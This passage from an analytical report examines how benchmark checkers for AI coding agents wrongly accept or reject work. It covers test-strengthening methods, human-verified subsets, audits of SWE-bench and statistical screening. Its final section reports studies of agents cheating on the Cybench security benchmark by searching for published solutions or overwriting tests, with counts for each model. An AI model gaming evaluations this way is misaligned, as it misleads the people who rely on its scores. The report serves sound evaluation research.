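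With the researchers' margin of ± 9.4 points on the 28.6%, that estimate becomes a range of roughly 5 to 8 points. The uncertain patches matter more, because the scores would be about 18 points too high if all of them were wrong. Both calculations assume that the 594 patches neither method flagged are correct.

### UTBoost

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write new tests from the issue, the existing tests and the project's code. It runs these tests on the original fix and on each accepted patch, then flags any patch whose results differ from the original fix's. One task was to make the plotting library seaborn handle missing data when fitting a curve. The existing test covered only data with values missing from both variables. UTBoost added a case with values missing from just one, and an accepted patch from an IBM agent raised an error.

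On SWE-bench Verified, UTBoost found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 agent patches previously accepted for those tasks, the new tests rejected 92. UTBoost also found faults in the program that reads the test logs, which sometimes mistook a descriptive line for the name of a test. Repairing the program revealed that 79 accepted patches had failed. Together, the two methods rejected 169 different patches, two of which failed under both.

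The researchers recalculated the December 2024 leaderboard for the 45 agents whose patches were available. Eleven changed position. The leader, an Amazon agent, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with a competitor that fell from 54.2%.

### SWE-ABS

Two of UTBoost's researchers also worked on *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much more aggressive method that uses GPT-5 to strengthen tests in two stages.

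The first stage looks for code that the tests never run:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the original fix and its tests, then writes tests for more unusual cases.
2. It reviews these tests and loosens any that depend on details of the original fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class.
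4. If the tests do not run some of those lines, GPT-5 adds tests that do.

The second stage looks for mistakes in code that the tests run but do not check properly. GPT-5 writes "mutants", which are patches meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. In one task, a file reader had to recognize the word "NO" in any capitalization, and the mutant accepted only "NO" and "no". The majority of three language-model verdicts determines whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the original fix. If a wrong mutant passes the first stage's tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If a mutant equivalent to the original fix fails, the tests are too narrow, and GPT-5 loosens them.

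The paper's main example comes from the web framework Django. The task is to change how Django gives a password to the command-line client of the PostgreSQL database. The new code must put the password in an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the original fix first converts the password to text. The existing test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. SWE-ABS added a test with a number as the password, and all 25 failed.

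Whether those 25 patches are wrong is debatable. In the paper's summary, the issue is a request for the new mechanism and does not mention non-text passwords. A reviewer using the PatchDiff study's categories could reasonably call the patches uncertain.

The researchers reran the 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%) and lowered the average score by 14.56 percentage points. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The previous runner-up took first place with 65.40%.

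All 30 agents changed rank, but they had started within 8.4 points of each other, so moderate differences in how many points they lost were enough to reorder them. The researchers also regraded 29 models that had worked with only a command line, whose original scores ranged from 8% to 74.4%. None of those moved more than three places.

Most of the fall came from GPT-5's first draft of the tests, which lowered the average score by 10.34 points. Adding tests for code that had not run increased the drop to 11.30 points, and using mutants increased it to 14.56.

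### Valid patches that the new tests reject

All these methods use the original fix as the standard of correct behavior, so a test can require an arbitrary detail of that fix. This happened in a SWE-ABS task for the testing tool pytest, which crashed when displaying binary data. The original fix displays the data safely and shortens it to 42 characters, a limit the issue did not specify. One generated test required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, and would have rejected a working patch with a higher limit.

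Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this kind of fault in 53 tasks. They revised or removed the faulty tests before calculating the results above. Their paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues object that this figure counts tasks with faulty tests, not valid patches that the tests rejected.

Even after the revision, the tests for those 53 tasks rejected 501 patches. If agents originally passed these tasks as often as the others, the revised tests rejected about 43% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, compared with 17% on the remaining tasks. The original tests may have been unusually weak, or the revised ones may still be too narrow. Keeping the old verdicts for all 53 tasks reduces the rejected share from 19.8% to 15.2% and the average fall in score from 14.56 to 11.22 points.

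Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, 14 to wrong types or mishandled limits, and 4 to other errors. They had no category for valid or uncertain patches, so the results do not show how many rejections were mistaken. If they had looked for valid patches in a random sample of 100 rejections and found none, the rule of three would have put the share of valid patches among all rejections below about 3%. The paper's description of all 2,184 rejected patches as "semantically incorrect" is therefore stronger than its evidence, especially since two thirds of the PatchDiff sample was uncertain.

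For UTBoost, two researchers with four years of testing experience reviewed the flagged disagreements and agreed on whether inadequate tests were the cause. UTBoost does not report how many disagreements they dismissed, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

Wu and colleagues describe an older program-repair experiment that ran generated tests on 257 patches researchers had labelled correct. The tests flagged 16 of them. Further inspection showed that ten of the flagged patches were wrong and the other six were false alarms.

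SWEPatchTest measures how well generated tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. In the most successful setup, the tests failed on the original code and passed on the original fix for 59.29% of tasks. Only 9.21% of tasks had tests that also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong. The labels came from the benchmarks' official tests, so errors in those tests may have caused some of the disagreements. Still, passing on the original fix is weak evidence that a test will judge other patches correctly.

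Stronger tests also leave existing false rejections in place. SWE-ABS lowered the average score by 16.46 points on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved. If scores on that benchmark were already too low, as Datacurve's audit suggests, adding tests moves the average score further from its true value, even if every new rejection is justified.

### The same patches under different tests

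Yu, Cao and colleagues also applied UTBoost to their 11,041 patches, which allows a direct comparison of the two methods. The table adds the results for the 877 patches in the PatchDiff study:

| Method | Accepted patches | Rejected or flagged | Average fall in score if all count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the projects' own tests | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 4.5 points |
| PatchDiff | 877 | 260 (29.6%) | 17.3 points |
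| UTBoost | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, old verdicts kept for 53 tasks | 11,041 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |

SWE-ABS rejected 21 times as many patches as UTBoost, so an evaluator who had relied on UTBoost would have concluded that the old checker accepted almost no wrong patches. The agents, tasks and patches were the same, so the gap comes entirely from the new tests. SWE-ABS used a newer model, showed it the original fix, and added the search with mutants, so the comparison does not show which of these changes mattered most. The costs were similar, at $2.50 per task for SWE-ABS and $1.60 for UTBoost.

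In this comparison, UTBoost rejected patches on only 10 tasks, although its own paper had found 26 with inadequate tests. A task counts here only if at least one patch fails, and the 30 newer agents may have avoided some mistakes that earlier agents made. The number of tasks found to have weak tests therefore depends on which agents' patches the researchers use.

Even the same method gives different results with different models. On a random sample of 50 tasks, the researchers ran SWE-ABS with GPT-5 and then with the open-weight model GLM-4.7. Both versions rejected patches on 31 tasks, but the average score fell by 19.40 points with GPT-5's tests and 15.93 with GLM-4.7's.

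Two searches of the same patches can also give a rough estimate of the errors that both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. In the PatchDiff study, the projects' own tests found 68 wrong patches, and PatchDiff flagged 45 of those, or 66%. An estimated 74 of all the patches PatchDiff flagged were wrong. If it catches 66% of the other wrong patches too, there are about 112 in total, 15 more than the two methods found, and the average score is about 7.5 points too high instead of 6.4. This estimate counts every uncertain patch as correct and assumes that the two methods miss errors independently. Both probably find obvious errors more easily than subtle ones, so the true total is likely to be higher.

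## Human-verified subsets and what they verify

Instead of strengthening a benchmark's tests, developers can leave the checker unchanged, have people review the tasks, and remove the faulty ones. The remaining tasks form a human-verified subset, of which SWE-bench Verified is the best-known example. Its reviewers mainly confirmed that the tasks were clear and that the tests would not reject valid fixes, so "Verified" does not mean that people confirmed the checker's verdicts.

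### The making of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the review. OpenAI was using the original SWE-bench to track how well models could work on their own, and suspected that faulty tasks made the models look less capable than they were. In one task, the issue reported that a function in the library scikit-learn ignored its "copy" setting, but the tests required a deprecation warning whose exact wording the project's developers had settled in a discussion the model could not see.

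OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. To qualify, they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers reviewed each task separately. Each gave it two scores from 0 to 3, one for whether the issue was too vague and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long a fix would take and could report any other major problem.

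OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem.

| Result of the review | Share of the 1,699 tasks |
|---|---|
| Issue too vague | 38.3% |
| Tests might reject valid solutions | 61.1% |
| Removed for any reason | 68.3% |

About 539 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many of the longer ones as possible and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

The reviewers often disagreed. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, measured agreement in the published marks with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the clarity of the issues (0.21 elsewhere in the paper), both below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for reliable labels. Seven researchers then spent about 882 hours applying the same questions to 840 tasks from another dataset, and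 their agreement never reached that minimum.

Letting any one reviewer remove a task catches more faults but also removes many sound tasks. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 40% of the real faults and wrongly objects to 20% of the sound tasks. Three reviewers together would miss only 6% of the faults, but they would remove 49% of the sound tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably too strict.

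### The question about tests

In OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the question on tests appears under the heading "False Negatives". Reviewers had to say whether "all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests". A test that accepted every patch would deserve the best mark. Because reviewers weren't asked to look for tests that accept wrong patches, adding more reviewers doesn't help with this fault.

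The worst mark covers tests that are "too narrow/broad", but the form has no graded question about whether a wrong fix could pass. Reviewers could report that problem only under "other major issues", a yes-or-no question at the end. OpenAI's announcement gives tests that are easy to game as an example of such an issue.

For example, in one task that OpenAI presents as sound, a function in SymPy, the mathematics library, crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The only check the developers added to the tests uses the same expression. A reviewer gave the tests a 0, the best mark, because they would accept every correct solution. But they would also accept a patch that handled that expression as a special case and still crashed on similar ones, as long as it broke no existing test.

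The reviewers also judged only the tasks. Nobody compared the checker's verdicts on model patches with a reference judgement, so the review could not produce a false acceptance rate. On the same 500 tasks, SWE-ABS's stronger tests later rejected about a fifth of the patches the checker had accepted.

Oliva and colleagues automated the review with a language model that answers the same two questions, at a cost of $5.10 per 1,000 tasks compared with about $100,000 for human reviewers. It was 67% accurate at identifying the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had rejected. Because it uses the same questions, it also checks for tests that are too strict but not for tests that are too weak.

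### Two estimates of the remaining faults

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the five highest-scoring submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these for unclear issues or overly strict tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including the tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gives 10%.

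If the 40 were chosen at random from the 85, sampling error alone would put the first figure anywhere from about 4% to 8%. The second figure is probably too high, because a task that somebody has solved is less likely to be impossible. Brand and Denain add that patches can pass the tests and still introduce bugs, which would make scores too high, but their 5% to 10% does not include such patches.

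OpenAI found more faults when it returned to the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the original fix that the issue does not mention | 49 | 35.5% |
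| Tests check for functions that the issue does not request | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In an example of the first fault, the tests for the code checker pylint import a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a working patch fails if it gives the function any other name. In an example of the second, the developers of SymPy fixed three issues at once. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

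The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI also found a larger proportion of faults in its sample (59.4% against 35%), although that sample included tasks that o3 sometimes solved. Brand and Denain deliberately counted doubtful tasks as invalid, so they were not lenient. The results may differ because of the number of reviewers or their standards, and the weak agreement among the original reviewers suggests that such differences are normal. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still cites the 5% to 10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

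### What an audit of failures can find

Almost all the faults in OpenAI's table make the tests reject correct work. This does not show that the tests rarely accept wrong work, because the auditors chose tasks that o3 had failed. If a task's tests accept anything, o3 passes it in all 64 runs and the auditors never see the task. The audit could have caught weak tests only on tasks where some wrong patches passed and others failed.

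Suppose that a model attempts 500 tasks once each, with these results:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 320 | 30 | 350 |
| Wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

The pass rate is 76% and the true rate is 70%. If auditors review all 120 failures without a mistake, they will find the 30 wrongly rejected patches and raise the score to 82%. This moves the score further from the true rate, because nobody reviewed the passes, which include the 60 wrongly accepted patches. An audit of the failures alone can show only that the true rate is between 6% (if every pass is wrong) and 82% (if every pass is right).

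An audit of failures gives an upper limit for the corrected pass rate, and an audit of passes gives a lower limit. The maintainer review in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is an audit of passes.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

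The audit began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, language-model agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they could see the automated analysis and use it as supporting evidence.

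| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of the 286 reviewed | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Weak tests as the main fault, share of all 731 | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Unlike the February audit, this one had a category for weak tests, which OpenAI calls "low-coverage tests". They check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The two reviews differed most on this category, with about 30 tasks in one and 69 in the other, so the number of tasks suspected of accepting wrong answers depends heavily on who does the review. OpenAI regards the agents' results as conservative.

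Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, and both percentages count them as sound. The percentages are therefore minimums, provided the reviewers judged the 286 tasks correctly. If 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken, the 22 additional tasks would raise the percentages to 30.4% and 37.1%. OpenAI could have limited this uncertainty by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks.

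The filter probably missed weak tests more often than strict ones, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts. Strict tests produce many failures, but a wrong patch that passes a weak test looks the same as a correct one unless someone reads it.

### Screening with solutions known to be wrong

A more direct way to find weak tests is to give them wrong solutions. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed reliable checkers for *VerifierBench*, their study of how well AI agents write checkers. They collected 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote several solutions for each. Some were correct in unusual ways, some contained ordinary errors, and some were designed to trick the checker.

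They then applied six checks:

1. Run the benchmark's checker on every solution and compare its verdict with the intended one.
2. Run it again from the same starting state to see whether the verdict changes.
3. Confirm which version of the solution and of the checker produced each recorded verdict.
4. Make sure that no two solutions look identical to the checker but have opposite labels.
5. Confirm that the solutions would expose a checker that always accepts, one that always rejects, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
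6. Disable or alter one part of the checker at a time and confirm that at least one verdict changes.

The last two checks test the set of solutions, because a checker can look perfect if the wrong solutions are too easy to catch. When a verdict differed from the intended one, the researchers went back to the task's requirements to decide which was right. They removed 45 tasks (16.9%) because of faults in the original benchmarks:

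| Benchmark | Tasks removed | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 35 | The program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | A browser that failed to start or timed out counted as a successful check |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | The same solution received different verdicts on repeated runs |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 5 | The answer key conflicted with the rules on leaving out default values |
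| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | The checker misread the test log and gave full credit to an empty report |

In 39 of the 45 tasks, the fault could let wrong work pass. OpenAI's audit in February had instead found mostly faults that reject correct work, largely because its auditors started from tasks that models had failed. On the three SWE-bench tasks, even a patch that changed nothing could pass. The developers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified were unlikely to notice this, because they read the tests and the fault was in the program that interprets the tests' output.

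The 16.9% figure is weak evidence about benchmarks in general, because one faulty program accounts for 35 of the 45 removed tasks. Repairing it might have allowed most of them to be kept. All the Terminal-Bench tasks were removed, compared with five of 50 from BFCL and three of 50 from SWE-bench Verified.

After the screening, the checkers for the remaining 222 tasks agreed with the intended verdict on all 4,993 solutions. The researchers had resolved every disagreement or removed the task, so this agreement does not mean that the checkers' false acceptance rate is zero. Yin and colleagues caution that agreement between a checker and a label does not prove that either is right.

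### Searching for invalid questions by statistics

Reviewing every question is expensive, and a benchmark such as MMLU has about 14,000. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the scores of many models to decide which questions experts should read first. They start from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If the average contains everything that the results reveal about a model's ability, and the model's answers are otherwise independent, the chance that model *i* passes question *j* must have the form

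$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-h_j)}}$$

where *s* is the model's skill and *h* is the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, which test designers have long used for human examinations. It implies that a more skilled model is more likely to pass every question, so passes on any two questions should be positively correlated. A question that strong models fail and weak ones pass breaks this rule and is worth checking.

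The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each, and gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). This figure applies only to questions chosen for being suspicious.

Many of the faults were in the checker. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". A few faults gave wrong answers higher scores. One question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, was designed to get models to write a stereotyped character and used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote a story about actual birds scored better.

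Scores are enough to detect only some weak checkers. If the checker for one question has the same error rates for every model, the covariance between passing that question and passing another is *J* times what it would be with a perfect checker, where *J* is Youden's index. A mediocre checker therefore weakens the correlation without making it negative, and the weaker correlation makes the question more suspicious. If a checker accepts everything, every model passes, and the correlation cannot be calculated because the scores do not vary.

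People who review only a benchmark's questions and answer keys can miss many grading faults, as a comparison on GSM8K shows. Human reviewers had earlier marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or as having a wrong answer key. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o1 the first 100 questions together with several models' answers, then had people check its findings. About 30 questions were faulty, and 28 of those faults were in the grading. The earlier reviewers had not looked for grading faults, which appear only when someone compares models' answers with the grader's verdicts.

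Such faults can change a model's ranking. Stanford AI Lab reports in its summary of the research that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top on GSM8K after the revision.

### Faulty tasks and wrongly accepted outputs

All these reviews produce a share of faulty tasks, which is easy to mistake for an error rate. A task with weak tests inflates a model's score only when the model gets the task wrong and the tests let the mistake through. Over *N* tasks, the share of attempts that the checker wrongly accepts is

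$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}(1-\theta_t)\,a_t$$

where θ*ₜ* is the model's true success rate on task *t* and *aₜ* is the false acceptance rate of that task's tests.

Suppose that the weak tests in SWE-bench Pro accept half of the wrong patches they check. For a model that gets 60% of the tasks with weak tests wrong, this adds 1.2 points to the pass rate if 4.1% of all tasks have weak tests, and 2.8 points if 9.4% do. For a model that gets 10% of them wrong, it adds 0.2 or 0.5 points. These figures leave out any wrong patches that pass on tasks counted as sound, and no review of tests catches every gap. Datacurve's 8.5% for the same benchmark is probably a share of attempts, so it can't be compared with the 9.4%, which is a share of tasks.

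Models also pass many tasks that reviewers call broken. OpenAI puts the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro at 80.3%. If 249 of the 731 tasks are broken, a model with that score passed at least 105 of them. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026. If that run covered all 500 of the benchmark's tasks, the model failed 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible.

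OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. Some of these tasks may have been easier than the auditors thought, and the original fixes may also have been in the model's training data. In one task, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the issue did not clearly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the release notes of the web framework Django. Such a patch can be correct but, like a copied solution, is poor evidence of programming skill.

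To measure false acceptance, someone has to examine accepted outputs. *Agentic Rubrics*, from Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, did this by comparing test results with scores from a written list of criteria. When a patch passed the tests but scored poorly on the criteria, the low score reflected a substantive problem in 54% of cases. That percentage covers only these disagreements, not all accepted patches, so it is not a false discovery rate.

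### How removing tasks changes the score

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the subset, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Part of the increase came from removing tasks whose tests rejected correct work. But if GPT-4o passed 33.2% of all the tasks that survived the review, it must have passed about 8% of those OpenAI removed, so not all of those were impossible.

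Long tasks also make up a smaller share of the subset. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. In the subset, only 9% (45 tasks) would, even though OpenAI kept as many of the long ones as it could. This implies that the review removed about 88% of the long tasks and 63% of the shorter ones. Long tasks may have more faults, but they also give reviewers more to object to.

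OpenAI argues that the higher scores do not come only from easier tasks, because pass rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated length. This is reasonable evidence that the review removed impossible tasks, but the remaining tasks could still be easier within each group, since one group runs from 15 minutes to an hour. Vague issues, which are common in real work, also make tasks harder. Brand and Denain point out that the selection favours issues with clear descriptions and unambiguous solutions, unlike those most engineers face.

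Removing faulty tasks can make a score less accurate if reviewers looked only at failures. In the earlier example with 500 tasks, deleting the 30 tasks where the checker rejected correct work raises the pass rate from 76% to 80.9%. The true rate on the remaining 470 tasks is 68.1%, so the gap between the measured and true rates grows from 6 points to nearly 13. Reviewers need to look for both correct work that was rejected and wrong work that was accepted, on tasks chosen without regard to whether models passed them.

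Repairing a task avoids some of these problems because the benchmark keeps its size and range. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of work on websites. It clarified instructions, replaced crude text matching and added checks of what the agent had changed. It reports a reduction of about 11% in false negatives for one agent, but it also gives no figure for false acceptance.

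Removing even a few tasks makes scores harder to compare. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It expects a far smaller effect in practice because models have solved 11 of the 16 at least once. For GPT-5 Mini, the difference was 0.1 points. With 23 tasks missing, a score of 75% could correspond to between 71.6% and 76.2% on the full benchmark. Developers can remove this uncertainty by publishing which tasks they excluded and the result for each task they ran, so that others can compare models on the tasks that all of them attempted.

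## Why an error estimate does not carry over to other models and setups

The same checker can have different error rates for two models attempting the same tasks, because its mistakes depend on the kind of wrong output each model produces. Whether a comparison of the models remains valid despite these mistakes depends mostly on how far the rates differ.

### Equal error rates

If the checker has the same false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *r* for every model, the difference between two expected pass rates is

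$$p_A - p_B = (1-a-r)(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the multiplier is 0.85, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5 points. The better model still has the higher expected pass rate, as it would with any checker that is better than chance. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better can therefore use the raw scores.

The smaller gap makes chance more likely to reverse the models' order in a single run. Separating a model that is right 40% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time takes about 40% more attempts with this checker than with a perfect one.

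### Unequal error rates

Suppose two models are each right half the time and the checker never rejects correct work, but it accepts 5% of the first model's wrong outputs and 20% of the second's. The first model scores 52.5% and the second 60%. Running more attempts only makes this false gap of 7.5 points look more certain. The second model would match the first's 52.5% even if only 40.6% of its attempts were correct.

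When the false rejection rate is the same for both models but the false acceptance rates differ, the gap in expected pass rates becomes

$$p_A - p_B = (1-a_B-r)(\theta_A-\theta_B) + (1-\theta_A)(a_A-a_B)$$

The last product is the false gap. It grows with the share of wrong outputs, so it is largest on hard benchmarks. It can easily reorder a close leaderboard, such as the one where SWE-ABS's stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 agents.

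A pooled correction doesn't help here. If the evaluator labels equal numbers of wrong outputs from both models and combines them, the false acceptance rate is 12.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives corrected pass rates of 45.7% and 54.3%, which widens the false gap to 8.6 points. The shared correction in Fiedler's biology comparison failed because the judge's *J* differed between the models, at 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

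Differences this large also occur with unit tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how often HumanEval's original tests accept programs that the much larger HumanEval+ suite rejects. Across 17 models, all from 2024 or earlier, this false acceptance rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rate was strongly correlated with the models' accuracy, both on HumanEval (rank correlation 0.97) and for ten models on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks (0.95). A likely explanation is that a weak model's wrong programs usually fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only on unusual inputs that the original tests leave out.

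Using a false acceptance rate from the other end of that range can give an impossible result. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time, and the checker accepts 1.5% of its wrong answers and rejects none of its correct ones. The model's pass rate is then 11.4%. Correcting that with GPT-4o's false acceptance rate of 31% would give an estimated accuracy of −28%.

When a checker gives a score, part of the difference in error rates between models comes from where the evaluator sets the pass mark. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes on mathematics questions, using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. With one fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set the mark separately for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only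 9, about what chance would give. Setting the mark this way requires labelled answers from each model, and it can't be done with a unit test that returns only pass or fail.

Error rates also change between datasets. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a language-model judge to decide whether the items a model recommends are in a catalogue. The judge's error rate was 2.3% on the film catalogue MovieLens, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. The true rates may be higher, since the people labelling the items could see the judge's verdicts. Measuring the rates separately for each catalogue wasn't always enough. MovieLens had only three labelled items from outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates came out negative.

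### Three reviews of Cybench

Published estimates for the same benchmark can differ widely, as they do for the security benchmark Cybench. *Cybench* (2024) describes 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which competitors break into a system or examine a file to find a secret string, the flag. The checker compares the submitted string with the stored one. Many solutions are online because competitors publish them after the event.

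Three groups have counted the runs in which a model succeeded by a disallowed route, usually a search for a published solution. These counts depend on the models' behaviour as well as on the benchmark, so they are even less likely to carry over than ordinary error rates.

The US centre CAISI reports that models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. It found four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by the nine other models it lists. CAISI does not give the total number of logs, but these figures imply about 1,300. The logs came from older evaluations run for other purposes. A language-model tool searched them, and people confirmed every success that CAISI reported. The tool can miss cases, so 0.3% is a lower bound.

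The academic audit *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) counted only successful runs. It found cheating in 16 of 464 (3.4%) and implicated four models, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026).

Kouremetis and colleagues, who work at the security company Dreadnode, report a far higher figure of their own. They flagged 78 of 210 passes, or 37.1%. They ran 22 models once each on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks, gave the agents web-search tools and, in the baseline condition, told them nothing about cheating. A language-model judge read each transcript, and a program searched for suspicious patterns. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

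| | CAISI | Stein, Brown and colleagues | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes counted as cheating | 4 | 16 | 78 |
| Out of | about 1,300 runs (implied) | 464 passes | 210 passes from 506 runs |
| Published share | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |
| Models | 11, up to GPT-5 | four implicated | 22, up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Internet access | through general coding tools | enough to find published solutions | dedicated search tools |
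| What counts | a success obtained from a published solution | a success obtained from a published solution or by overwriting tests | a pass with any sign of a prohibited search or probe |

The published shares of 0.3% (CAISI) and 37.1% (Dreadnode) differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because CAISI divides by all runs and Dreadnode divides by passes. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's figure is 15.4%, about 50 times CAISI's. As a share of passes, Dreadnode's figure is 11 times the academic audit's.

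Differences in how the reviews define cheating account for some of the rest. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if it named the competition or the challenge, even when the model never opened a solution. Some of the 78 passes may therefore be tasks the model solved by itself after an improper search. The other two reviews counted only successes that the cheating produced.

Changes in the models probably matter too, but these reviews cannot isolate the effect. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model on both CAISI's and Dreadnode's lists. Neither group found it passing a task by cheating, but it passed no tasks in Dreadnode's baseline.

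The effect of the instructions is clearer, because Kouremetis and colleagues varied them while keeping the tasks and tools the same. A short instruction not to cheat reduced the flagged passes to 30 of 204, or 14.7%. A sterner one, which listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced them to 11 of 185, or 5.9%, so one paragraph in the prompt can change the estimate more than sixfold. The 5.9% is close enough to the academic audit's 3.4% that chance could explain the difference.

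The models may also have been able to do the flagged tasks honestly. Total passes fell by only 25 between the baseline and the sternest prompt, while unflagged passes rose from 132 to 174. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline, 11 of them flagged. With the short instruction, it passed 20, and none were flagged.

The pooled 37.1% is a poor guide to individual models. This table compares the unflagged passes at baseline with what an evaluator would get by removing 37.1% of each model's passes:

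| Model | Passes | Flagged | Unflagged | Passes less 37.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 4 | 15 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.3 |

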